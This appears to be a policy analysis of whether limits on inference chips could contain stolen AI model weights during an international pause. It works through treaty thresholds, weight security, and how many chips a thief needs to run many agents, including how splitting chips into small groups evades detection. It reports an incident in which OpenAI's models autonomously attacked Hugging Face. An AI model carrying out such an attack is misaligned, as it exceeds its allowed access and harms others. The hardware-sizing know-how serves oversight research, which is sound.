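# Controls on inference hardware as a backstop when model weights escape during an AI pause

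## What a pause would forbid, and what an escaped model changes

An AI pause is an agreement or law that halts the development of more capable artificial intelligence (AI), with monitoring to check that companies and governments comply. A pause can do this by restricting training, the process that produces a new model, while people keep using existing models. However, a finished model is a computer file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without the developer's help or permission. Security around the file is the first line of defence. Controls on the hardware that runs models could serve as a backstop, limiting the harm once the file is out. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, and this largely determines how much such a backstop can do.

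### Weights, training and inference

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. RAND, an American research organisation that in 2024 studied how to protect weights, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. Developers set the weights through training, an automated process that adjusts them a little at a time until the model's output is close to what the developers want. Pre-training comes first and uses very large collections of text and other data. Post-training then adapts the model, for example to follow instructions or write code.

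Inference means running a trained model. Software uses the model's weights to compute an answer from a user's text, without changing the weights. Anyone with the weights, suitable software and enough chips can do this as often as the chips allow. Engineers measure both training and inference in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on a chip. Training a model, which a developer does once, takes vastly more of these operations than computing an answer.

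Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, says a leading model's weights file is probably several terabytes, which makes stealing it "non-trivial but possible". Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and is a former OpenAI board member. A thief who succeeds gets the model's capabilities without needing the expert team, the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training, and can modify the model or build on it.

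*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts model weights with research know-how, which leaks through conversations, documents and glimpsed screens. Weights are easier to defend because a company can keep them on a few secured servers. But they also fit in a single file, so a thief who copies it has everything they need.

The developer also cannot get the weights back. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and a thief who is caught and hands over a disk may have made other copies. When customers use a model through the developer's own service, the developer can read their requests, refuse them or close the accounts. It can do none of this when a copy runs on someone else's chips.

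### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes that superintelligence built with current methods would most likely end in catastrophe. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the text of a possible treaty and a commentary on each article. The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would hold back superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. It defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections, under a council on which the United States and China would each have a veto.

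The core of the draft is a set of numerical limits.

| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no report |
| | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping AI chips together in one cluster | Up to 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed anywhere |
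| | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Running an existing model | No numerical limit | Allowed |

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a developer could not legally train its equal from scratch. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low first because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they have to use the amount of computation as a proxy for danger. Their second reason is that training methods improve. On the estimate they use, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. The draft also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips for this second reason.

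A developer who wants to train in the middle band must hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP before starting. American and Chinese inspectors on site must then approve the run in writing. The technical body may order a halt, and it may ask for copies of the model during and after training. Those copies add to the risk of theft because the weights must then be guarded in one more place. The draft requires the technical body to maintain robust security but doesn't specify how.

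Limits on FLOP are hard to enforce unless inspectors can see the chips, so the draft also has rules for hardware. Their unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has in its cluster. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if fast links join them (more than 25 gigabits a second between machines), or if their owner networks them to work on a task together. An ordinary office could therefore keep two servers with eight H100s each, but a third in the same building would bring the owner under the rules. Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than sixteen H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared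 facility, and would then need the technical body's approval to move any of those chips.

The threshold is sixteen H100s partly because an owner of that many unmonitored chips can do small experiments but would need a long time to break the main prohibition. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips work in a low-precision 8-bit number format and achieve half their theoretical speed, so sixteen perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, a training run takes 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins.

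The protection is weaker for a model that already exists. At the same rate, the chips would take about 73 days to reach 10^23 FLOP, the limit on further training of older models. Someone with stolen weights could therefore spend ten weeks adapting them on unmonitored hardware before exceeding any limit in the draft.

A lower limit on chips would further restrict what a thief could do with a stolen model, but it would be harder to enforce. Sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They consider even a limit of 16 chips challenging to enforce, and acknowledge that it might have to be lowered to 8.

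All of this concerns making models. The draft is permissive about running them, as it must be if people are to keep the benefits of the AI they already use. Monitored data centres may go on serving existing models, and a large part of the inspectors' job is to distinguish that work from forbidden training. One method exploits the fact that chips exchange far more data with each other during training than during inference. If inspectors allow only slow cables between groups of chips, the chips can still answer users' questions but can hardly train anything. This kind of restriction allows inference on any model, including a stolen one. To catch a stolen model, inspectors would also have to know which model the chips were running.

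### When running a model is itself dangerous

Scher and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and their case for pausing early rests on it. They write that once someone has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, governments must control inference as well as training. The same holds for a system that can do much of the work of AI research, because it could find more efficient methods that make up for the limits on hardware. Their framework concentrates on preventing training. They say that "controls on inference would require more invasive measures", but they do not work those measures out. They also say that it is not feasible to stop people from using open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for anyone to download, and that only large modifications can be stopped.

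They found this tolerable because, as of August 2025, they thought existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough for inference on them to advance the creation of superintelligence by much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That judgement is now out of date. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on July 16, 2026 that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had conducted the attack. Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that the leading companies increasingly use their models, some of them unreleased, to automate their own work. If a pause began now, inference on existing models would already be a concern in its own right.

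Controlling inference is a different task from controlling training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier study from the same institute, divide it into two conditions. Inspectors must know of every running copy of the model, and every known copy must have the intended oversight, such as a filter that checks requests and answers. While the weights sit in one data centre or a handful, inspectors can meet the first condition by guarding those buildings. Once a copy is stolen, they would have to look everywhere that has enough hardware to run it.

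For this reason, Scher and Thiergart list strong security for weights among the measures that governments must begin early, and write that "this may be the only chance to monitor inference". They estimate that securely confining weights to known data centres would take one to five years, but warn that security against the most capable states could take many years. The security measures would also have to work against insiders, including the developer and the government of the country where the data centre is located, since either might want an unmonitored copy.

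Scher and Thiergart consider ways to keep track of copies without relying on securing the file. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them, though the chips may not be secure enough. A more speculative idea is to keep a small part of each computation, such as one layer of the model, in a monitored data centre, so that no copy could work without it. Or a governing authority could restrict nearly all the world's AI chips so that they will not run a given model. Scher and Thiergart expect this last approach to take two to six years, and think it could build confidence but is unlikely to give strong guarantees. It might be feasible, though very difficult, for a model that needs more than about 64 of the best chips. They think it is probably infeasible for a model that runs on consumer hardware.

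These doubts are about whether the measures can provide certainty, and they come from a study whose assumed opponent is a well-resourced state that wants to cheat. The same measures may do better against weaker opponents, or for a more modest purpose than knowing about every copy.

A pause also keeps a stolen model competitive for longer. In an open race, newer models overtake it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which gives an idea of how fast a leading model loses its lead. When everybody stops, no better models arrive, so the stolen one stays near the best available for as long as the pause lasts. The incentive to steal weights therefore rises when the agreement comes into force.

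A more recent proposal would put some controls on inference from the start. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026), from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, argues for placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would walk through offices and data centres, question employees, and have read-only access to code, internal messages and records of what the chips are doing. They could then limit how long AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) may work without a human, and stop agents from launching training runs. They would monitor, but not cap, how much computing a company uses on inference for its own purposes. The main aim is to prevent AI systems from designing their successors with nobody in control.

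Choussat and Khoja's scheme monitors the use of models more closely than the MIRI draft does, but it covers less of the world. Inspectors in a laboratory can see what its agents are doing, but not what the same model is doing on rented or smuggled chips elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja describe AI development as inherently vulnerable to bribed or coerced employees, software exploits and spyware smuggled in through the hardware supply chain, any of which could give a rival state the models themselves. They argue that rivals therefore have few secrets to lose by accepting joint inspection. But if theft is that easy, the scheme has to deal with escaped weights through its other element, an audit of chip makers' production and sales records to find hidden computing. They designed that audit to expose large secret projects.

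### What thieves have taken so far

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented theft of the weights of a closed frontier model (one of the most capable models, with weights its developer keeps private). This is weak evidence that these weights are secure, because a company might not detect a theft, and a company or government that did might not disclose it.

Toner lists three confirmed thefts of AI-related material other than model weights. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and extracted information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court found Linwei Ding guilty of taking large volumes of confidential material from Google, much of it about the company's own AI chips. In April 2026 hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, a firm that supplies training data to leading American developers. That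 is the same order of magnitude as Toner's estimate for a weights file, so size alone is not much of an obstacle to stealing one.

The one famous leak of weights involved a model that had already been shared outside the company that made it. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week the weights were circulating on public file-sharing networks and Meta could not get them back.

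Distillation, which public debate often confuses with the theft of weights, means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, allegedly drawing billions of tokens (fragments of text) from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies call the practice the core of these companies' strategy. Toner, writing five months earlier, found it unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese developers keep up. Neither account involves stolen weights. Toner explains that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale but helps a rival train its own. A lock on the original weights would therefore not prevent it, but a pause would cover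 it as training if the run was large enough.

The attack on Hugging Face belongs in another category, although headlines used the word "escape." An agent can break into another company's systems over the network while its weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can then stop the attack by shutting the agent down, which it could not do if the weights had been copied to hardware outside its control.

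### Three controls, and what would count as success

Three kinds of control might still work after a theft. First, export controls and rules like MIRI's cap of 16 H100-equivalents would keep a thief from gathering many AI chips outside monitored facilities. Second, the developer would keep the model weights encrypted so that only licensed chips could decrypt and run them. Third, know-your-customer rules would require cloud providers to identify their customers and to report or refuse some of them.

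None of these is likely to stop every copy from running, so they are better judged by how well they limit use at scale, which means running enough copies of a model, fast enough and for long enough, to do work that a few copies could not. Scher and Thiergart hint at this distinction when they separate whether some hardware can run a model at all from whether it can do so efficiently. They note that if home computers can run a model, but far more slowly than data-centre chips, restrictions on data-centre chips could still be effective. Developers can also often get better results from the same weights by using more computation on each task, which is known as inference scaling. A thief who is short of chips may therefore have to choose between running many copies and running a few that use more computation per task.

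By this measure, a control can succeed by reducing the number of copies a thief can run at once. This would matter a good deal if the thief wanted thousands of agents to do work, but hardly at all if the thief needed one answer to a dangerous question.

A control may also succeed by causing delay. If a thief needs a year to assemble the chips, defenders have that year to repair vulnerable software or find the thief. The necessary delay depends on breakout time, which is how long a determined group would take to go from deciding to pursue a dangerous capability to having it.

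The remaining possibility is detection. Apart from its effect on training, the 16-chip rule helps here because it makes an unmonitored cluster itself a violation, so inspectors who find one can act without first proving what was running on it. A cloud provider that knows its customers may also notice a suspicious one, even if it cannot see what they are running. Detection is useful only if somebody then responds, and the MIRI draft reserves its strongest measures, from sanctions to military strikes as a last resort, for credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. A criminal group using a stolen model to commit fraud would not meet that test, so the ordinary police would have to deal with it.

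## Calculating how many chips a stolen model needs

A thief who has copied a model's weights still needs chips to run it. The number depends mainly on how much arithmetic the model needs for each piece of text and how much memory its weights fill. Companies rarely publish these figures for closed models, so this section uses as its example DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its size, training and running cost are public. It is well behind the leading models of late 2026, but the same method works for any model of known size.

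### Training compared with writing one token

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips multiply each weight they use by a number and add the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, uses the standard approximation:

FLOP to generate one token ≈ 2 × active parameters

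A model's active parameters are the weights it uses for a given token. In many large models, called mixtures of experts, these are a small part of the total. Most of the weights sit in separate blocks called experts, and a small routing component picks a few experts for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, gives the same numbers for DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1.

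Training costs about three times as much per token. The chips run the model forwards over a piece of text, at two operations per weight, and then work backwards to calculate how each weight should change, at about four more:

FLOP to train a model ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training its 37 billion active parameters took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. R1 had further training, and Scher and colleagues put its total at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

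Generating one token with R1 takes 2 × 37 billion, or 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP. The training therefore took as much arithmetic as generating 54 trillion tokens. One copy of the model running continuously at 21 tokens a second would take about 80,000 years to generate that many.

The gap looks about the same when measured in chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of that speed would take roughly 20 years to train R1. The more optimistic assumptions behind the MIRI draft's 16-chip threshold would cut this to eight years.

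DeepSeek's record supports the slower estimate. Training V3 alone took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Sixteen chips would need 20 years to run for that many hours. DeepSeek did much of this work in 8-bit arithmetic, yet each chip averaged only about a sixth of its theoretical 8-bit speed. At that pace, a thief with 16 chips would need about seven months, instead of ten weeks, to reach the MIRI draft's limit on further training of an older model.

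### Memory sets the smallest machine

A chip can use weights quickly only if they are in its own memory. At one byte (8 bits) per weight, R1 takes up 671 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a single server with eight of them has 640 GB, which is 31 GB too little. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB, enough to hold R1 with 609 GB left over.

The number of chips needed depends heavily on the number of bits per weight. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) puts the same 671 billion parameters at 1,250 binary gigabytes in 16-bit form. That is 1,342 GB in the decimal units chip makers use, slightly more than 16 H100s can hold. At 4 bits per weight, the model would shrink to about 336 GB and fit in five H100s, with some loss of quality.

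A mixture-of-experts model has to keep every expert in memory because it may use any of them for the next token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with Mixtral 8x7B, an older model that needs as much memory as a 47-billion-parameter model but as much arithmetic as a 13-billion-parameter one. A thief therefore needs enough memory for all of a model's parameters just to load it, even though the number of active parameters determines how much arithmetic each token takes.

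Memory also limits speed, because the chips must read the active weights from memory again for every token. In Erdil's simplest case, the time to produce a token is whichever of these is longer:

- bytes of weights read ÷ memory bandwidth (how fast the chips can read their memory)
- 2 × active parameters × number of requests in progress ÷ arithmetic speed

For R1 with a single request, 16 H100s must read 37 gigabytes. Each can read 3.3 terabytes a second, so reading the data takes 0.7 milliseconds. That is 300 times as long as the arithmetic, which takes about 0.0023 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle almost all the time.

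In practice the chips also lose time exchanging intermediate results, and Erdil finds that these delays limit speed at scale more than memory bandwidth does. Erdil's full model includes the delays and assumes speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Under these assumptions, H100s could run DeepSeek-V3 for one user at up to 215 tokens a second. They reach that speed with just 14 chips, and adding more would reduce it. A thief with 16 H100s could therefore finish a single task about as fast as someone with 100,000, though the larger owner could run many more tasks at once.

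The same formula applies to a server with no AI chips, which can also run R1. If the server has 768 GB of ordinary memory and can read it at 400 GB a second, reading the 37 GB needed for each token takes about 0.09 seconds, which allows up to 11 tokens a second. That is faster than most people read, and limits on AI chips would not affect such a server.

### What batching and the context cache add

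Reading the weights takes much longer than doing the arithmetic with them, so serving software batches requests, reading the weights once and applying them to every request in the group. On an H100 running a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) at 8 bits, reading and arithmetic take equally long at a batch of about 300 requests. Below that size, each extra request adds very little time.

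Batching helps a mixture of experts less than a dense model, because different requests use different experts. Erdil estimates the share of experts that the chips must read as 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b, where b is the batch size and s is the number of experts divided by the number active for each token. In DeepSeek-V3, each expert layer has 256 experts to choose from and uses eight per token, so s is 32. One request uses about 3% of the experts, ten requests use 27%, and a hundred use 96%. The chips must therefore read about 650 GB for a batch of a hundred, compared with 37 GB for one request. This is about 18 times the reading for 100 times the tokens, so each token still requires less than a fifth as much reading as it would without batching.

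Each request also needs memory for a context cache (engineers call it the KV cache). The cache holds intermediate results for all the text the model has read or written so far, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. It grows with the length of the text. V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each of 61 layers, or about 70 kilobytes per token at 16 bits each. At the maximum length of 128,000 tokens, one agent's cache takes about 9 GB. The 609 GB left over on 16 H100s would hold about 66 such agents, or about 260 if each used a quarter of the maximum length. The real numbers would be somewhat lower because the software also needs working space.

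These caches are small only because DeepSeek designed the model's attention, the part that relates each token to earlier ones, to keep them small. A model of the same shape with conventional attention would need about 4 megabytes of cache per token, so one agent at full context length would fill about 520 GB.

Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) gives these two effects, the extra experts to read and the extra cache to store, as the reason to serve DeepSeek's models on more than one machine. DeepSeek's technical report describes a much larger setup, with separate groups of chips for reading prompts and for writing answers, and at least 32 chips in each reading group and 320 in each writing group. In a writing group, each chip holds only one expert per layer, so it reads few weights and applies them to many requests. A thief with 16 chips can run the same model but cannot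 copy this arrangement, so each chip will produce fewer tokens.

### Larger models, and models of unknown size

R1 is small by the standards of 2026. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as the largest open-weight release as of late July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, Moonshot trained the model to work with 4-bit weights and released it in that form.

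At 4 bits each, 2.8 trillion weights take up 1,400 GB. The published files take up about 1,560 GB because the format needs scaling factors and keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. Holding them takes at least 20 H100s. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so a thief would probably need three servers, one more than the MIRI draft allows in one place outside declared facilities.

However, the draft's rule counts only arithmetic. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 GB of memory. Sixteen H200s would still count as 16 H100-equivalents, but they hold 2,256 GB, enough for K3 and many context caches. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters, but they judge that arithmetic matters more for training, which their rule is meant to prevent. For inference, memory matters more. A cap meant to hinder the use of stolen weights should therefore limit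 a cluster's total memory as well as its arithmetic.

K3 also needs less cache than its size suggests, because the stored record of earlier text has a fixed size in 69 of its 93 layers. The cache grows with the length of the text only in the other 24.

For closed models, nobody outside the company knows the most important input to this calculation, which is how many bits the developer uses to store each weight. Toner's estimate of several terabytes for a leading model's weights is a rough guide. A file of three terabytes would need 38 H100s or 22 H200s, too many for an undeclared cluster. But if that file stores 16 bits per weight, a thief could compress it to 4 bits and fit the resulting 750 GB on 16 H100s. If the developer already stores it at 4 bits, as Moonshot does, a thief could compress it much less.

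Even for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, Erdil's figures rest on an outside report about its design. They imply that an efficient set-up would use 100 H100s to serve about 213 requests at a time, or roughly two per chip. For DeepSeek-V3, it would use 54 chips to serve 247 requests, or nearly five per chip. If leading closed models are larger still, the estimates below, which are for R1, understate how many chips a thief would need to run one.

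### From chips to working agents

Formulas show what limits a system, but measurements are a better guide to how much it produces. In February 2025, DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours of its V3 and R1 service. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that the service took in 608 billion tokens, 342 billion of which it could retrieve from caches, and wrote 168 billion. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second. The service occupied about 1,814 H800s on average, so it wrote about 93 million tokens per chip per day, or 1,070 a second. At 21 tokens a second per user, that is about 51 simultaneous requests per chip.

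This average covers all the chips in the service, including those that only process prompts. For the machines that generate answers, DeepSeek's *open infra index* gives 14,800 tokens a second per eight-chip machine, or 1,850 per chip. The formula of two operations per active parameter per token implies that even this well-engineered service used only about a tenth of its chips' 8-bit arithmetic capacity.

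*Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI chips, gives a much less favourable figure. In its test, each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000, and each user received 50 tokens a second. Under these conditions, an H100 processed only 74 tokens a second in total. That total includes prompt tokens, so the model generated only about eight of the 74.

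The table applies both rates to three amounts of hardware. An "agent" is one copy of R1 generating text continuously. Real agents pause while their tools run, so the same hardware would support more of them, but agents doing long tasks may reread more text than DeepSeek's users supplied, which would reduce the number.

| Chips | Tokens written per day, DeepSeek's service | Agents at 21 tokens a second | Tokens written per day, SemiAnalysis test | Agents at 50 tokens a second |
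|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.5 billion | 820 | 11 million | 2 or 3 |
| 1,000 | 93 billion | 51,000 | 0.7 billion | 160 |
| 100,000 | 9.3 trillion | 5.1 million | 71 billion | 16,000 |

The two estimates of the number of agents differ by a factor of about 300, partly because of the speed that each user gets. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe a trade-off that every inference system must make, in which larger batches produce more tokens in total but each user waits longer for the next one. When SemiAnalysis looked for the highest total output regardless of the speed each user got, an H100 reached 1,376 tokens a second, nearly 19 times as many.

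Memory probably explains much of the rest. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, handled 982 tokens a second at 50 tokens a second per user, 13 times the H100's figure. The two tests did not use identical software, so memory may not account for the whole difference.

DeepSeek's rate is too high for a thief with 16 H100s, because it comes from a service with hundreds of chips working together. The lowest SemiAnalysis figure is too low for a thief who doesn't mind slow answers. The H100's best total output is a reasonable middle estimate. At that rate, 16 chips would write about 210 million tokens a day, enough for roughly 115 agents writing 21 tokens a second each. DeepSeek's rate is more realistic for thousands of linked chips, since DeepSeek achieved it on about that scale.

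Newer chips would raise all of these numbers. NVIDIA's *How to get best performance on DeepSeek-R1 in TensorRT-LLM* reports over 30,000 tokens a second from one machine with eight Blackwell chips, or about 2.6 billion a day. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*, the still newer B300 reached 1,779 tokens a second while giving each user 50 a second, 24 times the H100's figure. The B300's arithmetic speed is several times the H100's, but far less than 24 times, so counting in H100-equivalents understates how much a thief could do with it.

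### The thief's engineering skill

All of these figures come from skilled engineers working on models whose design is public. For an open-weight model, much of their work is free to download. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (May 2025) describes how the team behind the open-source serving software SGLang matched the performance of DeepSeek's own system. The team reports 22,300 output tokens a second per eight-chip machine, on a cluster of 96 H100s. vLLM, another open-source project, reports a sustained 2,200 tokens a second per H200 in multi-machine tests on the same family of models. NVIDIA publishes step-by-step instructions for reproducing its own results.

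A stolen closed model comes with no such community. A thief who took only the weights would have to work out the model's structure and write software to run it, and the first version might be very slow. SemiAnalysis tracked how fast DeepSeek V4, a later open-weight model, ran on chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD. Within 26 days of its release, AMD's engineers had made it run more than 100 times as fast as it did at first. A thief who never made such improvements would get no more from 1,000 chips than a good team gets from ten. A state could probably hire people who can do this work, and a thief who also stole the developer's serving code might not need them. The formulas can't account for either possibility, and either could matter more than the difference between 16 chips and 1,000.

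### Where "millions of copies" comes from

Discussions of advanced AI often assume that a developer could run an enormous number of copies of a model as soon as training ends. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, traces the number to a 2024 estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a leading model could run "millions" of copies of it. Ord also reports Amodei's estimate that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed.

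At DeepSeek's own serving rate, the 2,048 chips it used to train V3 could run about 105,000 copies. Running one million copies would take about 20,000 chips, and 100,000 chips could run about five million. Amodei's estimate is therefore plausible for a model of R1's size on a cluster of tens of thousands of H100s. K3 has nearly three times as many active parameters as R1, so 100,000 chips might run 1.8 million copies of a model like it, if output per chip falls in proportion.

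Serving millions of requests at once is harder at top speed. A person typing 60 words a minute produces a little over one token a second, so 21 tokens a second is about 16 times as fast. In Erdil's efficient set-up, each request gets 116 tokens a second, close to 90 times typing speed, but 100,000 chips could serve only about 460,000 requests at once.

Ord points out that the number of tasks a set of chips can handle also falls when each task needs more computation. If a model needs 100 times as much inference to reach the required quality, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The 115 agents on a thief's 16 chips would then do the work of about one.

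Amodei's estimate applies to whoever owns the training cluster. A thief gets the weights without the cluster. Running a model for millions of users takes a lot of compute, even compared with training it. DeepSeek's service in early 2025 used as many chip-hours every 64 days as the whole training of V3. Running a single copy takes far less compute than training the model, but the gap closes as the number of copies grows.

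### Can a small holder run the model at all?

Sixteen H100s are enough to run a model the size of R1 at 8 bits per weight, and five are enough at 4 bits. A server with plenty of ordinary memory can also run it, but more slowly. Scher and Thiergart note that people can already run small models on laptops, so if a small model were dangerous, governments might have to monitor laptops too.

The number of chips needed to run the largest models depends on the type of chip and on how far the thief can compress the weights. K3 doesn't fit on 16 H100s but does fit on 16 H200s. A closed model of several terabytes might not fit on either. A cap on chips could therefore stop some small holders from running the largest models at full speed, but probably not from running them slowly. A criminal who wants one answer to a dangerous question needs only a few thousand tokens, and even a machine that generates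 one token a second could produce them in an hour or two.

### Can a small holder run many copies?

Sixteen H100s could probably run about a hundred agents on a model like R1, but perhaps only a few if the thief wants fast answers or can't set up the system well. They could run fewer agents on a larger model. A hundred agents could do serious damage in fraud or hacking, though they are a tiny fraction of what a developer can run.

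A holder of 1,000 chips could run as many as 51,000 agents at DeepSeek's rate. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could find a site of this size. The chips would cost around $31 million at 2025 prices, which a state, a large company or a successful criminal group could afford.

Splitting the chips up would make them harder to find. As Erdil notes, separate copies of a model need no communication beyond sending each request to the right copy, so a thief could keep about 1,000 H100s in 62 groups of 16, each with its own set of weights. The MIRI draft forbids governments from dispersing chips to evade the rule, but inspectors would have to find several of the sites and link them to each other before they could tell the limit had been broken.

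Scattering the chips in small groups would make them less efficient. At the middle estimate of 115 agents per group, the 62 groups could run about 7,000 agents, roughly a seventh of what the same chips might support in one well-run cluster. To run millions of agents, a thief would need tens of thousands of H100s even at DeepSeek's rate, and several times as many if they were in small groups.

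## Measured trends in the cost of running a model

How much a thief can do with 16 or 1,000 chips changes from year to year because of two opposing trends. Developers get better results by spending more inference on each hard task, which makes a leading model more expensive to use and so helps a backstop that relies on scarce chips. But the price of reaching any fixed level of ability falls several-fold a year, which weakens the backstop. A thief whose weights never change may benefit from only part of that fall.

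### Why inference scaling could make theft less worthwhile

The best argument for using controls on inference hardware as a backstop comes from Ord, who considers a future in which training compute stops growing while developers use 100 times more compute on each task. A thief who takes the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model. At the scale on which companies use leading models, running costs would be far larger than training costs. The saving from theft also shrinks over time, because the cost of training a model to a given standard falls about fourfold a year.

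Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two uses of compute:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Using 100 times more inference is two orders of magnitude, and each counts as 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute. The total is 1.4, so the model performs about as well as if its developer had used 25 times more compute for pre-training. The 0.7 comes from estimates that range from 0.5 to 1, so the true equivalent could be from 10 to 100 times. With 100 times more inference per copy, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies.

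That figure is right for a thief who already has the weights and is deciding how to use them, but it overstates the difference between reaching the same ability through more pre-training and through more inference. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses the approximation that a model's parameters grow with the square root of its training compute. A model with 25 times the pre-training would have five times the parameters and cost five times as much per token. Since the inference route multiplies the smaller model's cost per task by 100, it allows a twentieth as many copies as the larger model would, rather than a hundredth.

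The larger model also needs more chips to load. A model with five times the parameters of DeepSeek-R1 would fill 42 H100s at 8 bits per weight, while R1 fits on 16 no matter how long it works on each task. So if developers rely on inference scaling instead of larger models, limits on chips become better at restricting the number of copies and worse at stopping someone with few chips from running the model at all.

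Ord (2025) softened the claim in the October revision of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. In this version, stolen weights lose only "somewhat" in value, except to thieves who want excellent performance on a few tasks, such as finding out how to get chemical or biological weapons. Inference scaling helps these thieves because it lets more models reach the standard they need.

By a rough calculation, this takes little hardware. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 10,000 tokens and the thief allows 1,000 times as many, or ten million. Sixteen H100s running R1 can generate about 210 million tokens a day, enough for 21 such answers. By the rule of thumb, each would be as good as an ordinary answer from a model with about 126 times the pre-training.

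In practice the improvement would often be smaller. Ord notes that gains from extra inference tend to level off after a few orders of magnitude, and that researchers need substantial time to raise that limit. Extra inference helps most when a program can check the answer, as in some mathematics and programming, or when the task has many steps. Even so, OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

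Prices support Ord's premise that the best results take more and more inference. Gundlach and colleagues combined scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with the prices companies charged for the tokens used, from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that the cost of running the leading models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, as models grew and wrote longer chains of reasoning. At those rates, a 100-fold increase takes between 1.6 and 4.2 years. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.

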